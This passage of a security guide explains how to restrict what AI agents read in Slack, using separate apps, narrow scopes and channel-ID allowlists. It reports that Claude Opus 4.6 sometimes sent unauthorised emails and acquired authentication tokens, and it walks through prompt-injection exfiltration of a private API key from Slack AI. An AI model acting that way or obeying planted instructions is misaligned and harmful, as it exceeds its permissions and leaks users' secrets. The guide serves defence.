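# Limiting what an AI agent can read in workplace chat: separate apps per feature and channel allowlists

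## How a chat agent comes to read more than its task needs

Many companies connect AI agents to workplace chat systems such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call to carry out a task. It might search old messages, read a thread and post a summary. To do any of this, it needs a credential from the chat platform, and a broad credential can let it read far more than the task requires. For example, an agent that sorts support requests may need to read only two channels, but a common search permission covers every public channel in the workspace.

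Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The principle is hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. A phone app has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can settle its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the right permissions change with each request. An agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should have different permissions.

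In chat, a company can partly avoid this difficulty if it wants an agent for a few standing jobs, such as summarising incidents or sorting support requests. It knows these jobs in advance, so it can work out which channels each one involves. Each such job is a feature, and the channels it needs to read are its read set.

### The parts of a chat workspace

A workspace is an organisation's area on Slack, and a large organisation may have several. In Slack's *Conversations API*, a conversation can be a public channel, a private channel, a direct message, a group direct message or a channel shared with other organisations. Every full member of a workspace can find and read its public channels without joining them, but a private channel is open only to its members.

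Software joins a workspace as a chat app, which has its own identity, permissions and credentials on the platform. In Slack, the app's bot user is its service account, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. According to Slack, an app starts with no access and can do only what its scopes allow. A scope is a named permission, usually for one kind of action on one kind of conversation. For example, Slack's *channels:history* scope lets an app read messages in public channels that someone has added it to.

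Scopes attach to tokens, the credentials an app presents with each request. A bot token lets software act as the app itself, and a user token lets it act for a particular person. According to Slack's *conversations.history method*, software with a bot token can read the history of conversations the bot belongs to, while software with a user token can read the history of all public conversations and every private one the token's owner belongs to.

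Workspace search covers many channels at once, by keyword or by meaning, and it loosens the membership rule. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, the person searching must belong to the workspace but can find messages in public channels they have not joined. Searching private channels and direct messages requires a user token and that person's consent. In February 2026, Slack replaced a single search scope with separate ones for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group direct messages (Slack, 2026). Only the public-channel scope is required. A company can therefore withhold the other three from a search app, but it cannot use these scopes to choose which public channels the app searches.

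Slack released an MCP server on the same day. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Slack's tools run on user tokens and can search messages and files, read a channel's complete history, and send messages.

### From a question to the text the model reads

Suppose an engineer tags the company's agent in a channel and asks what is delaying a product launch. Six decisions about access come before the model has the material to answer.

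1. Slack delivers the message to the app, which it does only for channels to which someone has added the bot. Whoever invited the bot made the first decision.
2. The agent's program passes the question to the model together with a list of tools. The builder decides what is on the list, and an agent without a search tool cannot search.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, say a search for the product's name. At this point a language model is choosing what to read, guided only by the text in front of it.
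4. The program sends the call with a token. Slack checks whether the token's scopes cover that kind of conversation, and then which conversations the bot or the user may open.
5. For a search from inside Slack, the place of the question matters too. A question in a public channel brings back public results only, even if the user has granted access to private ones. A question in a private channel can draw on that channel and on all public channels in the workspace, and a question in a channel shared with another company can draw on that channel alone.
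6. Slack returns the results, at most 20 to a page. On request it adds the messages before and after each top result, an option in Slack's *assistant.search.context method*. The agent's program then places all of this in the model's context, the body of text from which the model works. The builder can filter the results first, but has to write that filter.

The platform checks whether the app or person may open a conversation and where the question came from, but not which messages the task requires. The engineer's question may have needed only one project channel, yet the search covered every public channel in the workspace and ranked the results by relevance, regardless of who wrote them. A search from a program outside Slack has no channel of origin to narrow it, so it can cover everything the user has given the app access to.

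### Three ways excess reading does harm

Text in one channel can change what an agent does with text from another. This can happen through prompt injection, where someone places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream and cannot reliably distinguish them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the ability to act on what it reads is often useful to an agent. For example, an agent summarising one issue may learn from the page that a second issue matters, and rightly read that too. In their view, the harmful cases differ in where the text came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

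The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes injection dangerous the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. In 2025 he applied the term to Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the security firm Aim Labs had found a flaw of this type, so the problem is not limited to Slack. Broad read access in a chat system provides the first two, because the same search can return both confidential messages and anything a colleague has posted.

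Excess reading can also do harm without an attacker, when an answer reaches people who could not have opened its source. An agent that belongs to both a private personnel channel and a general channel can read in the first and reply in the second. Slack guards against this in search with its rule about where the question is asked, but access to a channel's history depends only on the token and on membership, so there the agent's builder has to prevent the leak.

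Finally, the agent itself may go beyond its task. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as reporting that in 2026 its model Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens in internal pilot use. A narrow token limits what such behaviour can expose, provided the agent cannot reach a broader one.

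### The Slack AI case of August 2024

The Slack AI feature let people query their workspace in plain language. The main account of its weakness is *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which the security firm PromptArmor published on August 20, 2024.

In the firm's scenario, a user keeps an API key (in effect, a password for software) in a private channel with no other members. An attacker has an ordinary account in the same workspace but no access to that channel. The attacker, who doesn't need to see the key first, creates a public channel with no other members and posts one message there. The message resembles an answer to a question about the key and contains an instruction to show an error notice with a link whose address includes the key. When the user asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both the user's note and the attacker's message, and the model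 follows the instruction. If the user clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's server.

The two messages ended up together because Slack treats a public channel as open to everyone in the workspace, including people who haven't joined it. Slack AI could therefore use a channel that nobody else had ever visited to answer any user's question, and it put relevant public and private messages into a single context. Access control did not fail, since the user was entitled to read both messages, but the design had no safeguard against one message carrying instructions about the other.

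The attack was also hard to trace. In this demonstration, Slack AI cited only the user's private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, where a request for a manager's messages produced a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random. The firm also warned that Slack AI had begun using uploaded files as a source on August 14, so an attacker might not need an account if an employee uploaded a document containing the attack. PromptArmor thought this would probably work but had not tested it.

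PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14 and sent more videos the next day. On August 19 Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, explaining that members can search public channels they have not joined and that "This is intended behavior." Slack described its permissions correctly but did not address PromptArmor's finding that a public message could make Slack AI leak private text retrieved alongside it. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

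Slack changed course once the report was public. In a statement on August 21, Slack (2024) said it had deployed a patch the day before, that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement gave no technical detail and did not mention PromptArmor. Slack did not directly confirm to the trade publication SC Media that the patched issue was the one PromptArmor had reported, though the dates and description match. These accounts report no theft by this route, so the case is best read as a demonstration.

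Slack's AI can still read much the same material as before. In March 2026 Slack said the AI's answers draw on public channels and on the private channels and direct messages the user belongs to. A Slack help page from January 2026 lists protections that include "context engineering" against prompt injection and a filter on web addresses against phishing. Customers on the Enterprise+ plan can also block the AI from reading individual channels, using the setting described in Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists*.

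Later reports describe attacks that don't need a click. Chat platforms often fetch a link as soon as it appears, to show a preview, and that request can carry data in the link's address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had already deprecated, and rates it critical at 9.3 out of 10. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the same risk for agents in messaging apps generally, and reports that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram.

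### What a channel allowlist would have changed

A channel allowlist is a list of the only channels a feature may read. In the 2024 case, an allowlist applied to the search results would have kept the attacker's message from reaching the model, because nobody would have listed a channel that only the attacker knew about. It would also have kept the user's private notes from any feature that didn't need them. This is hypothetical, because Slack AI was Slack's own product and customers did not control the code between its search and its model.

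A blocklist, which refuses the listed channels and permits all others, would probably have failed here, because an administrator would have had to notice the attacker's channel before restricting it. Slack's Enterprise+ setting works this way, leaving a channel open to AI until someone restricts it.

The rest of the attack would have remained possible. A colleague can post an injection in a listed channel, and a feature that reads customer requests has to take in text from outsiders. The model may follow an instruction there as readily as anywhere else. The link that carries the data out needs a separate control, because the allowlist doesn't affect it. Willison (2024) relayed one from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is to turn off link previews for the messages an app posts to Slack.

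Three measures together narrow what a feature reads. A separate chat app for each feature limits what that feature's credential can open on the platform. A tool-level filter, code between the agent and the platform that checks each call and result, limits what reaches the model. The channel allowlist determines which channels the filter lets through.

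## Decide which channels each feature must read

A company can write a channel allowlist once it knows which channels each feature must read. Finding this out mostly means asking the people who want each feature what it has to produce, which the company can do before opening Slack's settings.

An existing app's permissions are a poor starting point. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. According to the paper, excess access persists because accounts never use most of it.

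The examples below use an invented workspace with 240 public channels, where the company wants three features. The incident summary feature reads 6 public channels and runs 30 times a week. Support triage, which sorts incoming requests, reads 4 private channels and runs 200 times a week. A weekly digest reads 12 public channels, including 2 of the 6 that the incident summary feature reads.

### Record what each feature needs

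For each feature, the company writes down:

1. what triggers it, and how often;
2. which channels it reads;
3. how far back it reads;
4. whether it needs threads, files or search;
5. who sees the output;
6. who owns the feature and approves changes to its list.

For the invented workspace, the record might look like this.

| | Incident summaries | Support triage | Weekly digest |
|---|---|---|---|
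| Trigger | A mention in an incident channel | A new request | A schedule |
| Runs per week | 30 | 200 | 1 |
| Channels | 6 public | 4 private | 12 public |
| How far back | To the start of the incident | The new request and its thread | 7 days |
| Threads, files, search | Threads | Threads and files | None |
| Who sees the output | The whole workspace | The support team | The whole workspace |
| Owner | Engineering | Support | Communications |

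How a feature is triggered affects which tools it can use. An app that searches Slack with a bot token must present a code that Slack sends with a message or a mention. The digest starts on a schedule and receives no such code, so with a bot token it has to read channel histories instead of searching.

The owner can check the channel list by tracing each fact in a few past summaries that people wrote to the channel it came from. A channel that contributed nothing stays off the list, even if its name sounds relevant.

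A channel allowlist limits only part of what an agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which to apply least privilege: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the call, the amount of data returned, and the access a sub-agent inherits. The channel is one detail of the call. A separate limit on history matters because a feature that summarizes yesterday's outage does not need messages going back to 2019, even from the right channels.

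Threads and files go in the record because Slack handles them separately. An app uses different methods to fetch a full thread and channel history, and it needs separate scopes to search for files and to download them.

Search needs the most care because it's easy to overlook that it reads messages as well as locating them. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), an evaluation of how agents handle private information, includes tools for Mattermost, a chat system similar to Slack. Mattermost's search returns whole messages, so the evaluation treats everything a tool returns as something the agent could disclose, whether the tool is labeled "search" or "read". Slack's search also returns message text, so a feature that can search all public channels can read all 240 of them, and the record should show that.

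If an agent has both a broad search tool and a narrow reading tool, the company can't rely on the model to pick the narrow one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) provides a rule that can be adapted to check a feature's output. Under that rule, an agent's stored memory enters the model's context only if every current viewer belongs to the memory's original audience. If the agent can't establish who is viewing, it uses only public material. A company can apply the same rule when planning a feature by asking, for each channel in the read set, whether everyone who will see the output could have opened that channel. Triage may fail this check even though its output stays within the support team, because its four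 private channels may have different members. The company would then have to post the output where fewer people can see it or remove a channel from the read set.

The finished record is worth attaching to the request for the app's scopes. *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* (2026), by Slack's Kurt Kemple, recommends sorting scopes into those a company always allows, those that require approval and those it restricts. Kemple puts *channels:history* in the approval group. From that scope alone, a reviewer can tell that the app requests access to public channels, but not that it needs 6 of the 240.

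### When to split two features

Two features should have separate lists if they differ in sensitivity, audience or owner.

Two features differ in sensitivity when one reads material that would do harm if it ended up in the wrong place and the other doesn't need that material. The triage channels, for example, may contain customers' account details, which an incident summary doesn't need. Triage also reads text written by outsiders. If it shares an allowlist with the other features, an instruction hidden in a customer's message could direct the agent to read every other channel on that list.

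To check audience, the company applies the viewer rule to the combined set of channels that the features read. Incident summaries and triage each pass separately if their output channels are suitable, but they fail when combined because the whole workspace sees the summaries and only the support team can open the triage channels. Ownership matters because when two teams share a list, either can add channels that the other team's feature then reads, possibly without the other team noticing.

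Features that match on all three and read mostly the same channels can share an app. For example, splitting an incident summary from an incident timeline would double the upkeep and barely change what either can read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for judging least-privilege mechanisms by wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and a needless split adds to that burden.

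In the example, triage clearly needs its own list. It is less clear whether the incident summaries and the digest need separate lists, since both read public channels and report to the whole workspace, and only their owners differ. In a small company where one person looks after both, they could reasonably share one list.

### Write the list with channel IDs

Slack gives every channel an ID, such as C12345678. The allowlist should use this ID because channel names can change. According to Slack's *Rename a channel*, workspace owners and admins can rename any public channel, and ordinary members can rename any channel they manage. Slack's *conversations.rename method* also allows a channel's original creator to rename it through software. If the allowlist used names, any of these people could change what a feature reads without asking the feature's owner.

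OpenClaw has had two flaws caused by matching allowlist entries by name. NVD's *CVE-2026-32975 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that OpenClaw's allowlist for the messaging app Zalo matched groups by display name. An attacker could create a group with the same name as a listed one and get messages through to the agent. OSV's *OpenClaw*, from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a similar weakness in the list of people allowed to use the agent through Slack. Someone could match an entry on that list by changing their display name. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, channels must now be listed by ID unless an administrator allows name matching by turning on a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

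A name pattern such as *inc-\** would cover every incident channel at a company that opens a new one for each incident and can't list them in advance. But it would also cover any other channel that someone gives a matching name. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* describes this risk for Claude Tag, its shared Slack agent. It is safer to have the program that opens each incident channel add the new ID to the list at the same time.

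IDs can change too. Slack's *Using the Conversations API* warns that an ID's first letter may change when people share a private channel with another organisation, and that IDs can change in a few other circumstances. It suggests retrieving the list of channels regularly to catch this. If an ID on the allowlist changes, the feature loses access to that channel until someone corrects the entry, which is inconvenient but safe.

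A channel can also change while its ID stays the same. Since 2018, Slack has kept the same ID when someone converts a public channel to a private one, as Slack's *More reasons to be a conversations API convert* (2018) explains. The allowlist entry still matches, even if the members made the channel private because the discussion had become sensitive. Each entry should record whether the channel was public, private or shared when the owner approved it, so that a program can compare that with its current status. Slack advises reading the status from fields such as *is_private* instead of guessing it from the ID's first letter.

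### Allowlist or blocklist

The choice between the two matters most for channels that don't exist yet.

| Form of the list | A newly created channel | A renamed channel |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of IDs | Refused until someone adds it | No change |
| Allowlist of name patterns | Permitted at once if its name matches | May enter or leave the list |
| Blocklist of IDs | Permitted until someone adds it | No change |
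| Blocklist of name patterns | Permitted unless its name matches | May enter or leave the list |

The platform's own rules still apply to a channel the allowlist permits. For instance, a bot token can't read a new channel's history until someone adds the bot, but a search of public channels can cover the new channel immediately.

People are also more likely to notice a mistake in an allowlist than one in a blocklist. If the owner leaves a necessary channel off an allowlist, the summary will be missing something, and a reader is likely to complain. But a feature still works normally when an administrator leaves a sensitive channel off a blocklist, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

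A blocklist takes less work than an allowlist and refuses fewer reads when a feature needs nearly every channel. For a feature that needs only a few, it takes more work. Confining the digest to its 12 public channels would require 228 blocklist entries, plus another for every public channel created later. A blocklist is more useful as a second layer over an allowlist of name patterns, where it can exclude names that the patterns should never match.

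### Private channels, direct messages, guests and other companies

Approval to read a public channel shouldn't carry over to the following cases, which each need their own decision.

Both the feature's owner and the people who run a private channel should agree before the feature reads it. The company can either add the bot to the channel, which suits triage, or have the feature search on behalf of individual users. Search is less dependable for an ongoing job because each user must consent and can later withdraw consent, according to Slack's *search:read.private scope*.

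Features should not read direct messages by default. Direct messages have no channel owner who could approve access, and the people in them probably expect nobody else to read them. OpenClaw controls direct messages through a separate policy and leaves group direct messages off unless an administrator enables them. If a feature needs a group's discussion, the group can convert it to a private channel and invite the app, and the company can then add that channel to the allowlist.

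The viewer rule is harder to apply when a channel includes guests, who are people with limited access to the workspace, often contractors. Guests can't browse all the public channels, so even a digest drawn only from public channels can show a guest information from channels they can't open. Slack bars guests from using apps that rely on its AI features, but guests can still read what those apps post in channels they belong to. Anthropic's *Restrict access* describes a stricter default, in which Claude Tag doesn't answer in channels with guests. Even if an administrator gives it full access in those channels, it won't search the workspace or read other channels.

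If a channel is shared with another company, the company should decide separately whether the feature may read it and whether it may post there, because reading brings in text from people the company doesn't manage and posting shows them the output. A search app may already be reading shared channels, because Slack includes them in search results. The company should also reconsider any allowlisted channel that later becomes shared, since the owner approved it for a different group of people.

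### Questions that no fixed list fits

For some features, no one can list in advance which channels the agent must read. If employees can ask an agent anything about the company, the relevant channels depend on the question. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this difficulty for agents in general and add that the user who types the request may know little about security.

Limits that make one request safe can block the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* discusses an attack on a coding agent. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code. Answering questions in chat is a milder case because the agent only needs to read, and only the channels it needs change between requests.

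One option is to give the agent a fixed set of channels that answer most questions, such as announcements, company policies and the public help channels. This keeps the benefits of an allowlist, but some questions go unanswered. In those cases, the agent can tell the user it has no answer and suggest whom to ask.

Another option is to rely on the asker's own permissions, as Slack's search does. This protects other people's private channels from the asker, but it hardly limits the agent to what the task requires, since any full member can open all 240 public channels. The 2024 attack on Slack AI took place entirely within one user's permissions.

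The agent can also ask for approval when it needs more access. Slack's *Governance and trust* advises a narrow default that widens only when a user or administrator explicitly agrees. Its example, a request for permission to create documents, offers buttons for "Always allow", "Allow once" and "Deny". *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that the agent ask the user for a justification instead of simply refusing. But people tire of prompts, and "Always allow" turns a single exception into standing access. If the model writes the request, injected text could also shape the reason it gives and mislead the user, so the program should fill in the channel's name itself.

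These options work best together. The agent starts with a curated set of channels, asks for one-time approval to read any others, and never reads a channel that the asker can't. It should also have its own channel list, because features that need only a few channels would gain access to all of the agent's channels if they shared its list.

### How much separate lists reduce exposure

The invented example shows how much difference this makes. For each run, count the channels the feature could reach, then add up the counts for a week:

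exposure = sum over features of (runs per week × channels reachable per run)

With separate lists, multiplying each feature's runs by the channels it can reach and adding the results gives 30 × 6 + 200 × 4 + 1 × 12 = 992. A single shared list contains 20 channels (6 + 4 + 12, minus 2 duplicates), and all 231 runs can reach all of them. If every run can also search all public channels, each can reach those 240 channels and the 4 private ones.

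| Design (invented example) | Channels per run | Weekly exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 6, 4 or 12 | 992 |
| One shared list | 20 | 4,620 |
| Shared list plus search of all public channels | 244 | 56,364 |

The shared list multiplies exposure by nearly five, and workspace search multiplies it by about 57. Most of the increase from sharing comes from triage, because it runs so often. If triage keeps its own list and the other two features share a 16-channel list, the total is 1,296, which supports treating the decision to merge those two as a close one.

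The measure's main fault is that it counts every channel equally, though some are far more sensitive than others. Under the shared list, incident and digest runs can reach the private support channels, which adds only 124 to the total of 4,620. Those 124 may be the most harmful, though, because both features report to the whole workspace. If the company judged a private support channel fifty times as sensitive as a public one (any such weight would be a guess), the 124 would make up almost two thirds of the unnecessary exposure.

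The count also leaves out how many messages each channel holds, how far back a feature reads and who can post there. It measures what a run could reach, which is usually more than the run reads. It also rises with the number of runs, although the risk from a stolen token doesn't depend on how often the feature runs. Someone who steals the digest's token can open everything the digest covers at once, even though the digest runs only once a week.

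## Create a separate chat app for each feature

Slack issues one bot token per app in each workspace, according to DevRev, whose business software connects to Slack. Features that share an app therefore share a token, and each can use all of that token's scopes in every channel the bot has joined. For Slack itself to enforce different access for incident summaries, support triage and the weekly digest, the company has to register three apps.

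### Register and install the app

The company repeats these steps for each feature. Most come from Slack's *Creating an app from app settings*.

1. A developer creates the app on Slack's apps page, picks the workspace and names the app after its feature, for example "Incident Summaries".
2. Under "Bot Token Scopes", the developer adds the scopes the feature needs. The list of user scopes stays empty.
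3. An administrator reviews the request. By default any member can install an app, so the company must first turn on Slack's "Require App Approval" setting. Slack's *Security recommendations for approving apps* suggests asking, among other things, who will maintain the app and how long the workspace will need it.
4. The developer installs the app, and Slack displays its bot token, which begins with *xoxb-*.
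5. The developer stores the token where only that feature's program can fetch it.
6. In each channel on the allowlist, someone types */invite* followed by the app's name. Slack posts a notice there, so members can see which feature has joined.

If the developer adds a scope later, someone has to reinstall the app before it can use that scope, and the reinstall is a good time for a second review. Adding a channel takes only an invitation, so an app's channel list can grow with much less scrutiny than its scope list.

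Slack recommends storing tokens in environment variables on a developer's machine, set in a file that stays out of the code repository. In production, it recommends a secrets manager, a service that supplies credentials to programs when they run. The program should keep tokens out of its logs and error messages.

Slack can also restrict a token to particular IP addresses. The developer enters up to 20 addresses or ranges, and Slack rejects calls from anywhere else with an *invalid_auth* error. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but the feature has to run from fixed IPv4 addresses.

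A company can also use token rotation, which limits how long a copied token works. Rotating bot and user tokens expire after 12 hours, according to StackOne, which sells software connectors, and the program then needs a refresh token to get a new one. A thief who also copies the refresh token may be able to do the same. A company using a ready-made connector should check that it supports rotation, since StackOne's option for static tokens requires rotation to be off.

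### Choose the scopes

For the three features in the invented workspace, these scopes are enough.

| Feature | Scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summaries | *app_mentions:read* | Receives the mention that starts a summary |
| Incident summaries | *channels:history* | Reads public channels and their threads |
| Incident summaries | *chat:write* | Posts the summary |
| Support triage | *groups:history* | Receives new requests in private channels and reads their threads |
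| Support triage | *files:read* | Opens files attached to requests |
| Support triage | *chat:write* | Posts the result for the support team |
| Weekly digest | *channels:history* | Reads the week's messages in public channels |
| Weekly digest | *incoming-webhook* | Posts to one fixed channel |

Slack calls private channels "groups" in its scope names. The *groups:history scope* lets an app read a private channel and receive an event when a new message is posted there, so triage needs no other scope to detect a request.

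The digest posts through an incoming webhook, a web address that accepts messages for a single channel. The company may want the digest in an announcements channel that isn't one of the digest's 12 sources, and if the bot joined that channel to post, it could also read it. Slack's `chat:write.public` scope would let the app post without joining, but it would allow posts in any public channel. The webhook's address needs to be protected like a token, because Slack's IP address restrictions don't apply to webhooks.

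Several other scopes look useful for these features, but the company should leave them out.

| Scope left out | Why it is tempting | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| *search:read.public* | Finds related incidents | Search across all 240 public channels |
| *channels:join* | Saves inviting the bot | The ability to enter any public channel |
| *channels:read* | Looks up channel names | A list of every public channel |
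| *im:history* | Lets people ask the app for help privately | Direct messages sent to the app |
| *groups:history*, for incidents and the digest | Keeps working if a channel becomes private | Any private channel that someone adds the bot to |

Leaving out *groups:history* also helps if members make one of the incident channels private. The channel's allowlist entry still matches, but the app has permission to read history only in public channels, so Slack should refuse the next read. Slack also lists an event for this conversion that works with *channels:history*. The program can use it to alert the feature's owner, who then decides whether the private channel belongs on the list.

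PagerDuty's *Slack Permission Changelog* shows how the permission list grew for an app that helps engineers respond to incidents. In March 2025 PagerDuty added *im:history* so that people could message the app directly for help. In December 2025 it added *files:read* as an optional scope, which it requests only if a customer turns on the related settings. Both additions have a stated purpose, but an app that only writes summaries in a channel needs neither.

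A general-purpose agent starts with a much longer list of scopes. OpenClaw offers a "Minimal" set of Slack scopes for workspaces with strict policies, but even this set covers direct messages and the history of public and private channels. That is far more access than the digest needs, though it may well be the minimum for everything OpenClaw does.

*Less is more* (Ussery, 2026) suggests keeping the list of scopes short by naming the feature that uses each scope, removing any scope that no feature uses, and looking for narrower alternatives to the rest. This check is stricter when an app has only one feature. In a shared app, *groups:history* would pass because triage uses it, and the incident summaries and digest would get it too.

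Slack's *Less Is More* sets a similar test for apps in its public marketplace. Developers must explain how a working feature uses each scope, not just restate the scope's definition. Slack also looks more closely at apps that combine AI with broad scopes, such as the history scopes. Internal apps don't go through the marketplace review, but a company's administrators can ask for the same explanations.

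Scopes can't express everything in the record of what a feature needs. The digest needs only seven days of messages and no threads, but with *channels:history* it can page through a channel's entire history by making a call without dates. The history scopes also allow access to full threads, according to Slack's *conversations.replies method*. The tool-level filter therefore has to enforce the seven-day limit and block threads.

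### What a bot token and a user token can read

Slack has four history scopes, one each for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. None can be limited to specific channels, so the company can't request one for its six incident channels alone.

With a bot token, an app can read history only in channels the bot has joined. For any other channel, Slack returns a *not_in_channel* error. The table compares the two kinds of token, assuming each has the matching scopes.

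| Conversation | Bot token | User token |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel, joined | Yes | Yes |
| Public channel, not joined | No | Yes |
| Private channel | Only if the bot belongs to it | Only if the person belongs to it |
| Direct messages | Only conversations that include the app | All of the person's conversations |
| Search of public channels | Yes, with a code from a recent message or mention | Yes |
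| Search of private channels and direct messages | No | Yes, where the person has access and consents |

The same scope can therefore grant very different access depending on the token. Slack's *im:history scope* lets an app with a bot token read what people write to it, but lets an app with a user token read that user's direct messages with colleagues.

Search is the main gap in the membership rule for bots, because it also covers public channels the bot hasn't joined. Adding Slack's `search:read.public` scope would let the incident app reach 240 channels instead of 6, even though its bot would still be a member of only 6.

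Apps that run as steps in a Slack workflow, an automated sequence that a person starts, are also an exception. Slack's *Tokens* describes a temporary token for these steps that expires within 15 minutes. The token lets the app access a private channel the bot hasn't joined if the person who started the workflow belongs to that channel and either started the workflow there or selected the channel in its form. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility". It may suit an occasional job better than permanent membership, but a list of the bot's channels no longer shows everything the feature can read.

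### How an app gains access to more channels

Granting the *channels:join* scope is the easiest way to lose the membership limit. It lets a program add its own bot to a public channel without an invitation, through Slack's *conversations.join* method. Some tools encourage agents to do this. MCPBundles, which supplies ready-made tools for agents, has a tool for joining public channels, with an instruction in its description to call it when a read fails with *not_in_channel*. This is convenient for a general assistant, but it directs the agent to bypass the membership limit when Slack enforces it. A company that installs such a tool should remove it from the agent's tool list and withhold the scope, so that Slack refuses the call even if an update restores the tool.

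People can also widen access by inviting a bot to more channels. A member may add the incident bot to a project channel because its summaries are useful, without realising that it can now read the channel's entire history. The risk is greatest for the triage bot, whose *groups:history* scope lets it read any private channel it is added to. If a support manager adds it to a private channel about staff performance, Slack will let it read that channel just as it does the four support channels.

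The company can look for unexpected memberships by comparing the bot's channels with its allowlist. Slack's `channels:read` scope lets an app list public channels and their members, so a small audit app with no history scopes could make this comparison for the incident and digest bots. Triage's private channels need a separate check. An audit finds the problem only after the bot has joined, so the tool-level filter has to refuse reads from the new channel in the meantime.

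Builders often add search scopes so that an agent can answer more questions, but an agent can do useful work without them. Gumloop's *My Agent Can’t Search Slack* describes an agent-building platform where search scopes are optional, and agents without them can still read and write in specific channels. A feature with a known list of channels, like all three examples, can read those channels directly.

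User tokens can widen access further. Suppose the head of engineering installs the incident app and it requests *channels:history* and *groups:history* as user scopes. Slack then issues a token that can read all 240 public channels and every private channel they belong to, which might include ones about hiring or a planned acquisition, without anyone inviting the bot. A new engineer's token would have much less private access, so what the feature can read depends on who clicked "Allow".

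This is easy to do by accident, because the person who installs an app is often an administrator or a senior engineer. Slack recommends bot tokens for most purposes, partly because the app keeps working if the person who installed it leaves. Older integrations also need checking, because they may still use legacy custom-integration tokens, which carry the full access of the person who created them. Slack no longer recommends these tokens and advises building a single-workspace app with only the necessary scopes instead.

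### What separate apps protect against

Separate apps help most clearly when someone steals a token. The digest's token gives access to 12 public channels, and the triage token gives access to 4 private ones. With a single app in all the same channels, a thief could read all 20 with any copy of the token. An employee who stole the digest's token would learn little, since any full member can already read those channels. An outsider would learn more, but still couldn't reach the customer details in the triage channels.

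Separate apps also limit what a misled agent can do. If a hidden instruction in a customer's request tells the triage agent to read the incident channels, Slack blocks it because the agent has only the triage token. The agent could still misuse the four support channels it can read, and those may be the most sensitive of the 20.

When something goes wrong, the company can use Slack's *auth.revoke* method to cancel one feature's token and leave the other features running. In the example, cancelling the triage token would stop 200 of the 231 weekly runs, while cancelling a shared token would stop all 231. Separate tokens may also help a team act faster, because people hesitate to switch off a credential when they don't know what else depends on it.

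Separate names also make activity easier to trace. People can see which feature posted a message from "Support Triage", but they would have to work it out if the name were "Company Assistant". Each program should still keep its own log of the channels it reads, because reading a channel leaves no message for members to see.

### When separate apps make no difference

Registering three apps achieves little if one program has all three tokens. For example, if a developer puts the tokens in environment variables and runs every feature from the same process, anyone who takes over that process can read all three, and so can an agent that can run commands there. The company needs to run each feature separately and set up its secrets manager so that each program can fetch only its own token.

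The same problem arises if one agent has tools from all three apps. Even if the tokens are stored separately, the agent can read all 20 channels, and it can read an instruction in a support channel with the triage app and then follow it with the incident app. A coordinating agent that passes tasks to three smaller agents can recreate the problem if it also receives everything they read.

A Slack configuration token belongs to one person in one workspace and can manage all of that person's apps there. An agent with such a token could try to change the scopes of all those apps, so none of the three features should have one. People with access to an app's settings page can also copy the app's token. Slack's security guide includes a script that lists each app's collaborators, which helps the company remove people who no longer work on the app.

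Finally, text can pass from one app to another through a shared channel. If the triage app posted its results in a channel that the incident app reads, a customer's hidden instruction could survive in the triage summary and reach the incident agent. Slack recommends that apps ignore messages written by a language model. When an incident summary needs information from triage, it is safer to pass on fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and leave out the customer's wording.

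### The smallest unit of access in Teams and Google Chat

Microsoft Teams groups channels into teams. Its closest equivalent to Slack's bot membership is resource-specific consent, which lets an app read data in the team or chat where someone has installed it. The *ChannelMessage.Read.Group* permission lets an app read messages in that team's channels, so access to ordinary channels can't be limited to less than the whole team. A separate permission, *ChatMessage.Read.Chat*, covers a single chat.

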